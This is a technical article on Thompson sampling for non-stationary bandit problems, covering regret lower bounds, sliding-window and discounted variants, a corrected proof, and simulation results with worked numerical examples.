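When the leading arm declines, Thompson sampling receives low rewards in every round but gives them too little weight. When a neglected arm improves, almost all the rewards the algorithm receives come from an arm that hasn't changed, so no reinterpretation of the data would help.

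### A limit for every algorithm

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, used the difficulty of noticing when a rarely played arm improves to prove a lower bound on the regret of any algorithm. In their argument, an inferior arm becomes good during one of many possible periods. An algorithm that seldom plays the arm will probably not play it during that period.

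Start with a stationary problem in which the best arm has mean $\mu_1$ and an inferior arm has mean $\mu_K$. Let N be the expected number of times the algorithm plays the inferior arm in T rounds. Cut the rounds into M blocks of τ rounds each, and pick one block at random. During that block only, raise the inferior arm's mean to $\mu_1+\delta$, so that it becomes the best arm. This changed problem has just two breakpoints, one at each end of the block. The argument then goes as follows:

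1. In the stationary problem, the inferior arm gets N/M plays per block on average.
2. Let α be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the arm's ordinary rewards and its improved rewards. Each play during the good block supplies α units of evidence, on average, that something is different. The whole block supplies about αN/M.
3. By Pinsker's inequality, this much evidence can shift the probability of any event by at most $\sqrt{\alpha N/(2M)}$. The block has τ rounds, so on average the change can bring the arm at most $\tau\sqrt{\alpha N/(2M)}$ extra plays there.
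4. Every round of the block in which the algorithm plays another arm loses at least δ.

Together these give

$$\text{regret after changes} \;\ge\; \delta\left(\tau - \frac{N}{M} - \tau\sqrt{\frac{\alpha N}{2M}}\right)$$

The algorithm loses more reward if it misses a longer block, but it is also more likely to detect one. Since M is about T/τ, the right-hand side is largest when τ is about 8T/(9αN). The square root then equals 2/3, and N/M is small, so the algorithm misses at least about a third of the block and loses about 8δT/(27αN).

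The last step replaces N with regret. Each play of the inferior arm in the stationary problem loses its gap, $\mu_1-\mu_K$, so N is at most the stationary regret divided by that gap. Therefore

$$\text{regret after changes} \;\ge\; C\,\frac{T}{\text{stationary regret}}, \qquad C = c\,\frac{\delta\,(\mu_1-\mu_K)}{\alpha}$$

The constant C grows with δ because missing a better arm adds more regret. It grows with the gap because each exploratory play then adds more regret, so a given stationary regret allows fewer such plays. It shrinks as α grows because a few plays are then enough to reveal the improvement. A larger jump raises both δ and α, so missing it adds more regret, but fewer plays are needed to detect it. The number c is 32/27 in the 2008 version and 2/3 in the published one, *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Switching Bandit Problems* (2011), while the steps above give about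 8/27. The difference doesn't affect how the bound grows with T.

With arm means of 0.6 and 0.4 and a temporary rise to 0.9, α is about 0.75. Over 10,000 rounds, the formula gives N ≈ 114, so the change is best hidden in a block of about 104 rounds, in which the learner would normally play the inferior arm only about once. The guaranteed loss is about 10, less than the stationary regret of 23. Over a million rounds, stationary regret rises only to about 34, but the guaranteed loss rises to nearly 700.

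The theorem requires N to be between 64/(9α) and T/(4α), or between about 9 and 3,300 plays in the 10,000-round example. The lower limit keeps the hidden block to at most an eighth of the run, and the upper limit makes it at least three or four rounds long. Algorithms outside this range also fail. One that plays the arm only a fixed number of times, however long the run, will miss a good stretch that lasts a constant fraction of the run, while one that plays it more than T/(4α) times has regret proportional to T even when rewards don't change.

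Garivier and Moulines wrote the proof for deterministic algorithms and noted that it extends to randomized ones. An algorithm's random draws have the same distribution in the stationary and the changed problem, so they don't help it tell which problem it faces. Only the rewards do, and the proof already accounts for those. The proof therefore applies to Thompson sampling too.

### The same cause for optimality and failure

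Thompson sampling has logarithmic regret in stationary problems, and any algorithm with this property must have regret of at least order T/ln T in some problem with two breakpoints. The denominator of this bound comes from the number of times the algorithm plays worse arms, which Thompson sampling keeps to Lai and Robbins's minimum. Playing these arms so rarely saves reward, but it also makes the algorithm fail to detect when one improves.

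Every algorithm faces a tradeoff between its regret on stationary problems and its regret after changes. If its stationary regret is R, its regret after changes is at least CT/R, so at least one of the two is $\sqrt{CT}$ or more. An algorithm with stationary regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ may achieve the same order after changes, but no algorithm can guarantee a lower order on both kinds of problem. The $\sqrt{KT}$ lower bound for stationary problems has a similar form, but its hard cases have gaps between the arms' mean rewards that shrink as T grows. Here the gaps can stay large, because the difficulty is not knowing when to recheck the other arms.

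*Multi-Armed Bandits with Non-Stationary Means* (Jones, Brennan and colleagues, 2021) gives a textbook version of the theorem with a simpler constant. For two arms with bell-curve noise, if R grows more slowly than T, there is a problem with at most two breakpoints in which the regret is at least T/(22R) once T is large enough. The proof uses the block in which the algorithm plays the inferior arm least, rather than a random block. It also sets the size of the improvement so that the few plays in that block supply only about one unit of evidence, too little to detect the change reliably.

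The lower bound on regret grows with the number of breakpoints. *On Limited-Memory Subsampling Strategies for Bandits* (2021) gives it as order $\sqrt{T\Upsilon}$ for $\Upsilon$ breakpoints in $T$ rounds. Roughly, if the run is cut into $\Upsilon$ equal parts with a good stretch hidden in each, every part adds about $\sqrt{T/\Upsilon}$ regret, for a total of $\sqrt{T\Upsilon}$.

This argument applies only if an arm's mean can rise. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2020) studies arms whose means can only fall and presents an algorithm that keeps logarithmic regret despite the changes. If an arm's mean never rises, its average over any recent stretch of plays is, apart from noise, at least as high as its current mean. Each stretch therefore gives an upper limit on the current mean, and the algorithm uses the lowest of these limits.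 After a drop from 0.6 to 0.3, a short stretch of recent plays soon gives a limit well below 0.6. The algorithm also doesn't need to check neglected arms for improvements, because they can't improve. A learner can therefore react quickly when the leading arm declines and still keep logarithmic regret, while preparing for hidden improvements always adds some regret.

### When one change costs a fixed share of the run

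T/ln T is only a lower limit on the loss, and Thompson sampling can do worse. The limit applies even to an algorithm that spaces its rare plays of the inferior arm evenly over the run, but Thompson sampling makes most of them early. In the example of the neglected arm, the wait after the improvement was about a third of the time that had already passed. If the improvement always comes halfway through the run, the wait and the approximate loss both grow in proportion to T. The loss from a declining leader also grows in proportion to T.

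Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, proved losses of this size for other algorithms that keep their full history. They use *belief inertia* to mean that observations from before a change make an algorithm slow to revise its ranking of the arms. The bound above uses only the fact that an algorithm rarely plays some arm, whereas their examples also show how its past observations keep it from playing that arm.

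Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 0 in the first half of the run and 1 in the second. The random exploration in $\epsilon$-greedy tries the second arm about equally often in each half. That arm's observed average reaches 0.5 only after it has given as many ones as zeros, and with probability at least 1/2 this doesn't happen before the run ends. More exploration would speed up learning but waste more rounds. Mendelson and Tadmor show that the worst-case regret over $T$ rounds is at least $T/8$ for every value of $\epsilon$.

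In their example for UCB, every arm pays 0 at first, so the algorithm plays them equally often and neglects none. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, this can last for 1,200 rounds, after which one arm pays 1 and the other about 0.175. Half the time, the algorithm tries the worse arm first after the change. That arm's average rises fast enough to make up for its shrinking bonus, while the better arm's score stays at the low level set by its 600 old zeros, so the algorithm plays the worse arm for the remaining 8,800 rounds.

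Thompson sampling would probably escape this trap. With identical posteriors, it would soon try both arms, and the arm that pays 1 would accumulate successes much faster. Mendelson and Tadmor's theorems don't cover Thompson sampling, so the argument that its regret is proportional to T relies on the approximate calculations above.

*Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (2022) argues that Thompson sampling can do badly even with a correct model of how rewards change, because it does not account for how soon new information will go out of date.

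### The failures in simulation

Garivier and Moulines also simulated a bandit with three arms over 10,000 rounds. The first arm had a mean reward of 0.5 throughout, the second had 0.3, and the third had 0.4 except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it had 0.9. They compared UCB1 with EXP3.S, an algorithm built for arbitrary changes, and with two versions of UCB that forget old rewards, but they did not test Thompson sampling.

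UCB1 performed best of the four until the first change, and it reacted to that change very quickly. After the second change, it took a very long time to return to the first arm. The two forgetting versions lost much less time, but their settings relied on knowing the horizon and the number of breakpoints.

The slow return matches the example of the declining leader. By round 5,000, the third arm had roughly 200 plays at 0.4 and 2,000 at 0.9, an average of about 0.85. It would take about 7,800 more plays at 0.4 to bring that average down to 0.5, and only 5,000 rounds remained. UCB1's bonus helps the first arm a little because that arm has fewer plays than the third, but by the end the bonus is small for both arms.

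UCB1 reacted to the first change faster than the example of the neglected arm would suggest, partly because it had neglected the third arm less. That arm's gap was 0.1 instead of 0.2, so UCB1 was still trying it every few dozen rounds. Garivier and Moulines point to the third arm's confidence interval, which was still very wide at round 3,000.

Another difference is that UCB1 plays the improved arm again in the round after a success. The success raises the arm's average by about 0.003 and shrinks its bonus by only about 0.0003, so its score goes up. Thompson sampling plays the arm again only if it draws another unusually high sample for it. The method used above for the neglected arm gives Thompson sampling a delay of roughly 400 rounds in this problem, much shorter than the 1,600 in the earlier example but longer than UCB1's.

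Recent simulations confirm that keeping the full history can hurt performance, but also show that it often doesn't. *When May a Bandit Leave Its Anchor?* (Gulati, Wang and Au, 2026) tests a variant of Thompson sampling that scores each arm by the higher of its posterior draw and posterior mean. The paper compares this variant with an algorithm that gives recent rewards more weight when they disagree with the long-run record.

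| Test problems | Regret per round, full history | Regret per round, adapting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,820 stationary problems | 0.0116 | 0.0294 |
| 4,500 runs on changing problems from earlier papers | 0.2157 | 0.1414 |
| 16,380 changing problems of their own | 0.0494 | 0.0540 |

The full-history algorithm lost about 50% more than its competitor on the problems from earlier papers. But it lost slightly less on Gulati and colleagues' own changing problems. Forgetting discards useful evidence when old rewards are still a good guide, and in those problems this slightly outweighed the benefit of forgetting.

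## Keeping only a window of recent rewards

Sliding-window Thompson sampling uses only the rewards from the last τ rounds, which is the simplest way to stop thousands of old rewards from outweighing new ones. Trovò, Paladino and colleagues (2020) gave the first frequentist analysis of the method in *Sliding-Window Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Settings*. The Bayesian algorithms they knew of for changing rewards were heuristics without regret guarantees. Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2024) corrected an error in the 2020 proof in a paper with the same title.

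For Bernoulli rewards, the algorithm is called Beta-SWTS. In each round, the learner does the following:

1. For every arm, count the plays N and the successes S within the last τ rounds.
2. For every arm, draw a value from Beta(S+1, N−S+1).
3. Play the arm with the highest draw, and record the arm and its reward.

Suppose the window is 5 rounds long and the last five visitors to the news site saw headlines A, A, B, A and B, with a click, no click, no click, a click and a click. The posteriors are Beta(3,2) for A and Beta(2,2) for B. The site then shows B to a sixth visitor, who doesn't click. B's posterior becomes Beta(2,3), and A's becomes Beta(2,2) even though the site didn't show A, because the first visitor's click on A has left the window. If the site stops showing A, A's posterior returns to Beta(1,1) within five rounds. The learner also has to store the last τ arms and rewards so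 that it can subtract each one when it leaves the window, while ordinary Thompson sampling needs only two numbers per arm.

Fiandri and colleagues also analyze γ-SWGTS, a version for rewards that can take any value. It assumes that extreme rewards are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with variance λ². They credit it to their work on arms whose rewards rise as the learner plays them, which appeared as *Thompson Sampling-like Algorithms for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò, 2026). The learner draws each arm's value from a normal distribution centered on the arm's average reward in the window, with variance 1/(γN), where N is the arm's number of plays in the window. The regret guarantee requires γ to be at most 1 and at most 1/(4λ²). An arm with no plays in the window has no average, so the learner must play it immediately.

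The normal version also works for Bernoulli (yes/no) rewards, but it explores more than it needs to. For these rewards, λ is 1/2, so γ can be at most 1 and the draws have a standard deviation of at least 1/√N. The beta posterior's standard deviation is at most about 1/(2√N).

### The cost of forgetting when nothing changes

The window holds at most τ plays across all arms, so no posterior can become very narrow. With τ = 1,000, even an arm with mean 0.6 that the learner plays in every round has a posterior standard deviation of about 0.015. The learner loses more reward by replaying the worse arms, because the evidence against them expires and it has to gather it again.

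Lai and Robbins's formula gives a rough estimate of the cost if we replace the horizon with the window length. For means of 0.6 and 0.4 and τ = 1,000, the worse arm gets about

$$\frac{\ln 1{,}000}{\mathrm{kl}(0.4,\,0.6)} = \frac{6.91}{0.0811} \approx 85$$

plays in every 1,000 rounds, which lose 17 in expected reward. Over 50,000 rounds this adds up to about 4,260 plays and a loss of 850. The same formula gives a learner with a full history 133 plays and a loss of 27.

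The formula is accurate only for very long windows, and 85 is probably too high for this one. Suppose the window holds 25 plays of the worse arm, 10 of them successes. A draw from Beta(11,16) exceeds 0.6 about 2% of the time, so the arm gets about 22 new plays per 1,000 rounds while 25 old ones drop out of the window. The number of plays in the window therefore stays roughly at 25, although lucky and unlucky streaks will move it. Whether the true figure is nearer 25 or 85, it does not depend on how long the run lasts.

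In return, the learner detects changes much sooner, because it plays the worse arm once every 12 to 40 rounds. Thompson sampling with a full history played it about once in 400 rounds near round 5,000 in the earlier example with the same means. The window also helps when the leading arm declines. When arm A's mean dropped from 0.6 to 0.3 in the earlier example, a learner with a full history lost about 500 in reward before A's average fell to B's mean of 0.5. With a window of 1,000 rounds, A's average falls to 0.5 once a third of the old rewards have expired. That takes about 333 rounds, and the learner loses at most 67.

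### Learnable and unlearnable rounds

Fiandri and colleagues separate the rounds in which the window can mislead the learner from those in which it can't. Round t is *learnable* if, over the preceding τ rounds, the lowest mean of the arm that is best in round t is higher than the highest mean of any other arm. Otherwise it is *unlearnable*, because the window may contain rewards that make another arm look better.

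Suppose A's mean drops from 0.6 to 0.3 while B stays at 0.5. B is now the best arm, but for the next τ rounds the window still contains rounds in which A's mean was 0.6, so those τ rounds are unlearnable. If instead a third arm's mean rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while the best arm stays at 0.6, the change creates no unlearnable rounds.

Let U(τ) be the number of unlearnable rounds, and let Δ be the smallest difference, over all learnable rounds, between the best arm's lowest mean in the window and another arm's highest. For Beta-SWTS, the expected number of rounds in which the learner plays a given arm while another arm is better is at most

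$$O\left(U(\tau) + \frac{T\ln\tau}{\Delta^2\,\tau}\right)$$

The theorem doesn't restrict how the means change. It counts every unlearnable round as a mistake, which is pessimistic, since in the example above the learner recovers well before all the old rewards have expired. For γ-SWGTS, the bound has an extra T/τ term for the forced plays.

The second term comes from a counting argument. If the run is divided into blocks of τ rounds, the learner can play an arm at most n times per block while the arm has fewer than n plays in the window, because the arm's earlier plays in the block are all still in the window. Fiandri and colleagues set n to 4.5 ln τ/Δ². Once a worse arm has that many plays in the window, the probability that its average is misleadingly high is at most 1/τ in each round. The same bound holds for the probability of a misleadingly high draw from the posterior when the average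 is accurate.

### The error in the first proof

In the remaining case, the best arm loses because its own draw is low, which was also the hardest case in the proofs for fixed rewards. Trovò and colleagues tried to handle it with the counting argument. They concluded that each block could contain only a limited number of rounds in which the learner plays a worse arm while the best arm has few plays in the window.

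But the counting argument only limits how often the learner can play an arm while that same arm has few plays. In these rounds the learner plays a different arm, so the best arm's count doesn't rise, and the argument doesn't rule out the best arm being neglected for a whole phase between breakpoints. In an appendix, Fiandri and colleagues trace the mistake to equations 18 to 21 of the 2020 proof, which concern abrupt changes, and find it again in equations 70 to 72, which concern gradual ones.

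The new proof uses an inequality that doesn't rely on fixed means, taken from Agrawal and Goyal's simpler proof. It bounds the chance that the best arm loses because of a low draw by (1−p)/p times the chance that the learner plays that arm, where p is the probability that the arm's draw exceeds a threshold. The number of times the learner plays the best arm now limits its mistakes, and the counting argument does apply to those plays.

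The next step of the old proof does need a fixed mean, because it averages (1−p)/p over a binomial distribution. In a learnable round, however, the best arm's mean may have changed within the window. Fiandri and colleagues use a lemma showing that this average is no larger when the success probabilities vary than when they all equal the lowest of them, so the old calculation can be reused with the arm's lowest mean in the window.

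The corrected bound grows with T at the same rate as the one Trovò and colleagues stated. Qi, Guo and Zhu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved a bound of the same order, up to logarithmic factors, for a sliding-window version with the more general kind of rewards and abrupt changes. Their bound doesn't cover the beta posterior.

### Choosing the window length

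With abrupt changes, each breakpoint causes at most τ unlearnable rounds. The bound on plays of an inferior arm becomes

$$O\left(\Upsilon\tau + \frac{T\ln\tau}{\Delta^2\,\tau}\right)$$

A longer window increases the first term, because misleading rewards stay in it longer, and reduces the second, because the learner has to relearn less often. If we replace ln τ with ln T, the sum is smallest when the two terms are equal:

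$$\Upsilon\tau = \frac{T\ln T}{\Delta^2\,\tau} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \tau = \frac{1}{\Delta}\sqrt{\frac{T\ln T}{\Upsilon}}$$

Each term is then √(ΥT ln T)/Δ. The learner usually doesn't know Δ, so Fiandri and colleagues make τ proportional to √(T ln T/Υ) instead. The regret is then of order

$$\frac{1}{\Delta^2}\sqrt{\Upsilon\,T\ln T}$$

If Δ stays fixed as T grows, this is within a factor of √(ln T) of the lower bound for all algorithms, which is of order √(ΥT). Garivier and Moulines had proved the same rate for sliding-window UCB. The formula for τ also depends on Υ, which a learner rarely knows in advance.

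For T = 50,000 and Υ = 3, the formula gives τ ≈ √(50,000 × 10.82/3) ≈ 425, up to a constant factor. To see why the constant matters, suppose two arms with means of 0.6 and 0.4 swap places at each of the three breakpoints. In the table, every unlearnable round counts as a mistake, and ln τ/kl estimates the mistakes made while relearning.

| Window τ | Unlearnable rounds (3τ) | Plays of the worse arm from relearning | Total |
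|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 600 | 16,300 | 16,900 |
| 425 | 1,275 | 8,800 | 10,100 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,260 | 7,300 |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 1,650 | 10,600 |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 570 | 30,600 |

The total is smallest for a window of about 1,100 rounds, roughly 2.6 times the 425 from the formula. The true optimum probably differs from either value, since both columns overestimate the number of mistakes.

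The √T rate also depends on the gaps staying fixed while T grows. Mendelson and Tadmor removed this restriction for sliding-window UCB and proved that, for every window length from K to T, there is a problem with at most one breakpoint in which its regret is at least

$$\frac{\sqrt[3]{K\,T^2\ln T}}{20}$$

or T/20, if that is smaller. This grows with T^(2/3) instead of √T.

The argument uses a different problem for each kind of window. For short windows, the rewards never change, and the best arm always gives a small reward while the others give none. This reward is about √(K ln τ/τ), which is so low that the algorithm plays the best arm only when at least 15% of the plays in its window went to other arms. The algorithm therefore spends about 13% of the rounds after the first window on other arms, however long the run. For long windows, the problem has one breakpoint, after which the old rewards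 keep the algorithm on a worse arm until they can expire. The loss from short windows shrinks as the window length τ grows, while the loss from long windows grows in proportion to τ, so even the best choice of τ gives a loss of about T^(2/3).

Other algorithms do better on such problems. EXP3.S, for example, guarantees regret of order √(KT ln(KT)) when there is at most one breakpoint. However, for two arms and 50,000 rounds, Mendelson and Tadmor's bound guarantees a loss of only about 190, so the difference matters mainly for very long runs. Their proof doesn't cover Thompson sampling, but a similar limit seems likely, because sliding-window Thompson sampling also has to keep relearning when the window is short and can be misled by old rewards when it is long.

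### Gradual changes

When means drift, they may change slightly in every round, so counting breakpoints no longer makes sense. Fiandri and colleagues instead make two assumptions from earlier work. The first is that no arm's mean moves by more than σ from one round to the next. Over a window of τ rounds, it can then move by at most στ. If the best arm currently leads every other arm by at least Δ′, it has led them by at least Δ′ − 2στ throughout the window. The round is therefore learnable if Δ′ > 2στ.

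The second assumption limits the number of rounds in which any two arms' means are within Δ′ of each other to F·T^β, where F is a constant and β is between 0 and 1. The bound on plays of an inferior arm is then

$$O\left(F\,T^{\beta} + \frac{T\ln\tau}{(\Delta'-2\sigma\tau)^2\,\tau}\right)$$

A window that is too long now also increases the second term, because the means can drift further within it. With σ = 0.0001 and Δ′ = 0.1, the window must be shorter than 500 rounds for the bound to apply. The second assumption is also quite demanding, because a round counts as difficult even when the two close arms are both far worse than the best one. With many arms, some pair is likely to be close in almost every round. In that case β is 1, and the bound allows regret proportional to T.

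### Simulations with abrupt changes

Trovò and colleagues' simulations don't depend on the faulty proof. For abrupt changes, they divided the run into four equal phases, drew new means between 0 and 1 for each phase, and used a window of 4√(T ln T) rounds. For gradual changes, they used arms whose means rise and fall in turn, with σ = 0.0001 and a window of √T rounds. These are the average regrets with ten arms:

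| Changes | Rounds | Full history | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 10,000 | 1,251 | 470 |
| Abrupt | 100,000 | 10,927 | 1,632 |
| Abrupt | 1,000,000 | 98,312 | 5,493 |
| Gradual | 10,000 | 520 | 922 |
| Gradual | 100,000 | 13,253 | 5,529 |
| Gradual | 1,000,000 | 169,850 | 28,258 |

With abrupt changes, making the run ten times as long multiplies the full-history version's regret by about nine, which supports the earlier estimate that its regret grows in proportion to T. The sliding-window version's regret grows by a factor of about 3.4, close to √10 ≈ 3.2. The full-history version has lower regret in the shortest run with gradual changes, where the best arm changes only a few times and a window of 100 rounds is short for ten arms.

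Fiandri and colleagues ran a new comparison with ten Bernoulli arms and 50,000 rounds, averaging over 50 runs. They set τ to 4√(T ln T), which is about 2,940 rounds. The means change at rounds 15,000, 30,000 and 40,000:

| Arm | Mean in phases 1 and 3 | Mean in phases 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 2 to 8 | 0.2 to 0.5, in steps of 0.05 | unchanged |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

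At round 15,000, the leading arm becomes one of the worst, and an arm the learner has hardly played becomes the best. Both kinds of failure from the previous section therefore happen at once.

Ordinary Thompson sampling had the lowest regret in the first phase, before any change, when its full history was an advantage. It fell behind after the first change and got worse with each further one. Beta-SWTS performed best from early in the second phase until the end, by which time most of the other sliding-window algorithms had also overtaken ordinary Thompson sampling. γ-SWGTS did less well than Beta-SWTS, which Fiandri and colleagues attribute to its extra exploration. Rexp3 and Ser4, which don't use a sliding window, did worst overall, but their settings came from theory and might have needed tuning.

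The window helps so much here because it lets an arm's average fall quickly after its rewards drop. Arm 10 has about 14,000 plays by round 15,000. By a rough calculation, with a full history it would need about 3,500 more plays at a mean of 0.1 before its average fell to 0.5, the mean of the next-best arm that hasn't changed. With the window, this takes about 590 rounds.

The second experiment kept the same breakpoints but let the means of several arms oscillate by up to 0.1 within the phases. In each phase, the best arm's lowest mean stayed above every other arm's highest mean, so the oscillations created no additional unlearnable rounds. The results were similar.

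At this horizon, these simulations are better evidence for the method than the theorem. In the first and third phases, the two best arms have means of 0.6 and 0.55, so Δ is 0.05. The relearning term T ln τ/(Δ²τ) is then about 54,000 plays, more than the number of rounds in the run, even before multiplying by the constant factor.

### Sensitivity to the window length

Fiandri and colleagues first ran the abrupt-change experiments with a window of 2,940 rounds, then repeated them with windows of T^0.2, T^0.4, T^0.6 and T^0.8 rounds, or about 9, 76, 660 and 5,740. The shortest windows did badly because the learner kept exploring long after it could have settled on an arm. Beta-SWTS had its lowest regret with 2,940 rounds and γ-SWGTS with 5,740. With ten arms and a window of 9 rounds, γ-SWGTS can't learn at all, because it must play any arm missing from the window and at least one always is.

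Trovò and colleagues tested many window lengths in 2020. With abrupt changes over T rounds, the best window was about T^0.7 rounds, much longer than the √T that their theory recommended when the number of breakpoints doesn't grow with T. For 100,000 rounds, that is about 3,200 instead of 316. Using √T increased regret by less than 50% over the best window. Regret rose faster when the window was too short than when it was too long, and more arms required longer windows. One likely reason long windows do better than the theory suggests is that the learner can switch arms before all the old rewards expire.

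### Simulations with gradual changes

For gradual changes, Fiandri and colleagues again used ten arms and 50,000 rounds. Each arm's mean reward falls with its distance from a moving position, so the nearest arm is the best. The position starts midway between arms 5 and 6, reaches arm 10 around round 15,700, and moves back to arm 1 by about round 47,100. Every arm is the best at some point, and the best mean stays between 0.85 and 0.9.

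Beta-SWTS had the lowest regret of all the algorithms, including ordinary Thompson sampling, from round 30,000 onward. Between rounds 10,000 and 20,000, when arm 10 went from one of the worst arms to the best, Beta-SWTS's regret grew more slowly than any other algorithm's. γ-SWGTS had moderate results. Very short windows again led to too much exploration, but the longer ones all gave nearly the same regret, so the exact length mattered less than with abrupt changes.

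The theorem for gradual changes doesn't explain this success. A mean can move by up to 0.13 within a window of 2,940 rounds, so the theorem requires arms whose means differ by more than 0.26, but the means of neighboring arms here never differ by more than 0.1.

Min and Russo also simulated sliding-window Thompson sampling on drifting rewards. It performed well when the window length roughly matched the time scale of the changes. But a version of Thompson sampling that kept all its data and used the correct model of how the means changed did best in every setting they tried.

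## Discounting old rewards

A sliding window counts a reward in full for τ rounds and then drops it. Discounting instead reduces the weight of every past reward by a small percentage in each round. Raj and Kalyani (2017), in *Taming Non-stationary Bandits*, built this into Thompson sampling for Bernoulli rewards. Every arm has a success count S and a failure count F, which both start at 0. In each round, the learner does the following:

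1. For every arm, draw a value from Beta(S+1, F+1).
2. Play the arm with the highest draw.
3. Multiply the S and F of every arm by γ.
4. Add 1 to the played arm's S if the reward is 1, or to its F if the reward is 0.

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. (It is unrelated to the γ in γ-SWGTS.) With γ = 1, the algorithm is ordinary Thompson sampling.

A reward from n rounds ago has a weight of γⁿ, and the weights of all past rounds add up to at most 1/(1−γ). This limit is called the *effective memory*. With γ = 0.995, the effective memory is 200 rounds, and a reward loses half its weight in 138 rounds and nine tenths in 460.

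Step 3 also changes the arms the learner isn't playing. Suppose an arm has S = 40 and F = 60 when the learner stops playing it, while the leading arm has a mean of 0.6.

| Rounds without a play | Posterior | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of a draw above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(41, 61) | 0.40 | 0.05 | below 0.01% |
| 230 | Beta(13.6, 19.9) | 0.41 | 0.08 | about 1% |
| 460 | Beta(5, 7) | 0.42 | 0.14 | about 10% |

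The learner will usually try the arm again well before round 460. Each new reward will then also count for more, because there is less old evidence to outweigh.

Raj and Kalyani show why the posterior widens without moving much. If we ignore the prior, the mean μ is S/(S+F), and γ cancels out. The variance is μ(1−μ)/(S+F+1), which grows as S+F shrinks. With the prior included, the posterior slowly returns to Beta(1,1), so the mean also moves towards one half.

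### Discounting only the played arm

An earlier method, Dynamic Thompson sampling, discounts only the arm that the learner plays. *Thompson Sampling for Dynamic Multi-armed Bandits* (Granmo, Gupta and Agrawala, 2011) introduced it, dropping the usual assumption that each arm's reward probability is fixed. According to Raj and Kalyani, it works like ordinary Thompson sampling until the played arm's α+β passes a limit C. From then on, the learner multiplies that arm's old counts by C/(C+1) at each play, which keeps α+β at about C.

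With C = 200 the factor is about 0.995. If the learner plays the leading arm in every round, that arm's old evidence therefore fades at the same rate as under discounting with γ = 0.995, and the two algorithms respond to its decline about equally fast. But Dynamic Thompson sampling discounts an arm's evidence only when the arm is played, so the arm in the table would still have a Beta(41, 61) posterior after 460 or even 46,000 rounds without a play.

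If this arm's mean jumps to 0.9 while the leader stays at 0.6, the learner is as slow to notice as ordinary Thompson sampling is when a neglected arm improves. By a rough calculation, it tries the arm about once in 2,000 rounds, and a success then raises the arm's posterior mean only from 0.402 to 0.408. Raj and Kalyani describe this case as a weakness of the method.

Rested arms change only when the learner plays them, so freezing an arm's posterior between plays is the right choice. Discounting during that time wastes rounds on rechecking an arm that can't have changed.

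Raj and Kalyani tested both algorithms on four Bernoulli arms whose success probabilities followed sine waves with a period of 100 or 1,000 rounds. In a third environment, the best arm changed abruptly every 50 rounds. Over 5,000 rounds in the sine-wave environments, Dynamic Thompson sampling's regret per round started low and then grew, while that of the discounted version stayed low.

However, the two algorithms had very different settings. Discounted Thompson sampling used γ = 0.40, 0.75 and 0.60 in the fast, slow and abrupt environments, giving effective memories of 1.7, 4 and 2.5 rounds. Dynamic Thompson sampling used C = 25, 250 and 25, chosen by a rule of thumb. Part of the difference in regret may therefore come from memory length.

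Such short memories work only because the best arm in the two sine-wave environments gives a reward at least about 85% of the time, so a few successes in a row are enough to recognize it. With click rates of 6% and 5%, a learner with a four-round memory would choose almost at random. The effect of γ was also irregular. In the abrupt environment, regret was highest at γ = 0.95, which surprised Raj and Kalyani because a learner with that setting forgets faster than ordinary Thompson sampling does.

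An optimistic version of discounted Thompson sampling replaces any draw below the posterior mean with the mean itself. In experiments, it had lower regret than the plain discounted version, even when the environment changed quickly.

### A regret bound with normal distributions

Raj and Kalyani derived an exact formula for the probability that the learner picks the worse of two arms given their current counts, but they did not prove a regret bound. Qi, Wang and Zhu (2023), in *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved a regret bound for a version that draws from normal distributions. For each arm, the learner divides the sum of the discounted rewards by N, the discounted number of plays, to get a discounted average. It then draws a value from a normal distribution centered on this average, with standard deviation 1/√N.

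Since N is discounted, it can fall far below 1. An arm with N = 0.01 would have a standard deviation of 10, which is far too large for rewards between 0 and 1. The 2023 algorithm therefore caps the standard deviation.

The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor above 1−1/e ≈ 0.63 and a cap of at least about 0.06. With abrupt changes, the means can jump by any amount. The expected number of plays of a given arm while another arm is better is at most

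$$O\left(\Upsilon\,\frac{\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{T(1-\gamma)}{\Delta^2}\left(\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)^2\right)$$

where Δ is the smallest gap between the best arm and any other during the run. The two terms, for misleading old rewards and for relearning, correspond to those in the bound for a sliding window, with 1/(1−γ) in place of τ and larger logarithmic factors. Setting γ = 1−√(Υ/T) gives regret of order √(ΥT)(ln T)², so the bound grows with T at nearly the rate of the lower bound for all algorithms.

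Qi and colleagues revised the analysis in their 2025 paper, which covers only abrupt changes. The revised analysis allows the same general rewards as γ-SWGTS, with λ again measuring their spread, and removes the cap. Draws have a standard deviation of 2λ/√N, twice the natural value, which makes the proof easier. The table shows the recommended settings and the resulting bounds for fixed gaps.

| Method | Recommended setting | Order of the regret bound |
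|---|---|---|
| Discounting, 2023 | 1−γ = √(Υ/T) | √(ΥT) (ln T)² |
| Discounting, 2025 | 1−γ = √(Υ/(T ln T))/λ | √(ΥT) (ln T)^1.5 |
| Window, 2025 | τ = λ√(T/Υ) ln T | √(ΥT) ln T |

The 2025 bound contains a constant factor of e¹⁷, or about 24 million, for discounting, and e¹¹, or about 60,000, for the window. With constants this large, the theorem shows how regret grows but gives no information about its size at any realistic horizon. Qi and colleagues leave open whether the large constants and the extra logarithm come from the algorithms themselves or only from the proof.

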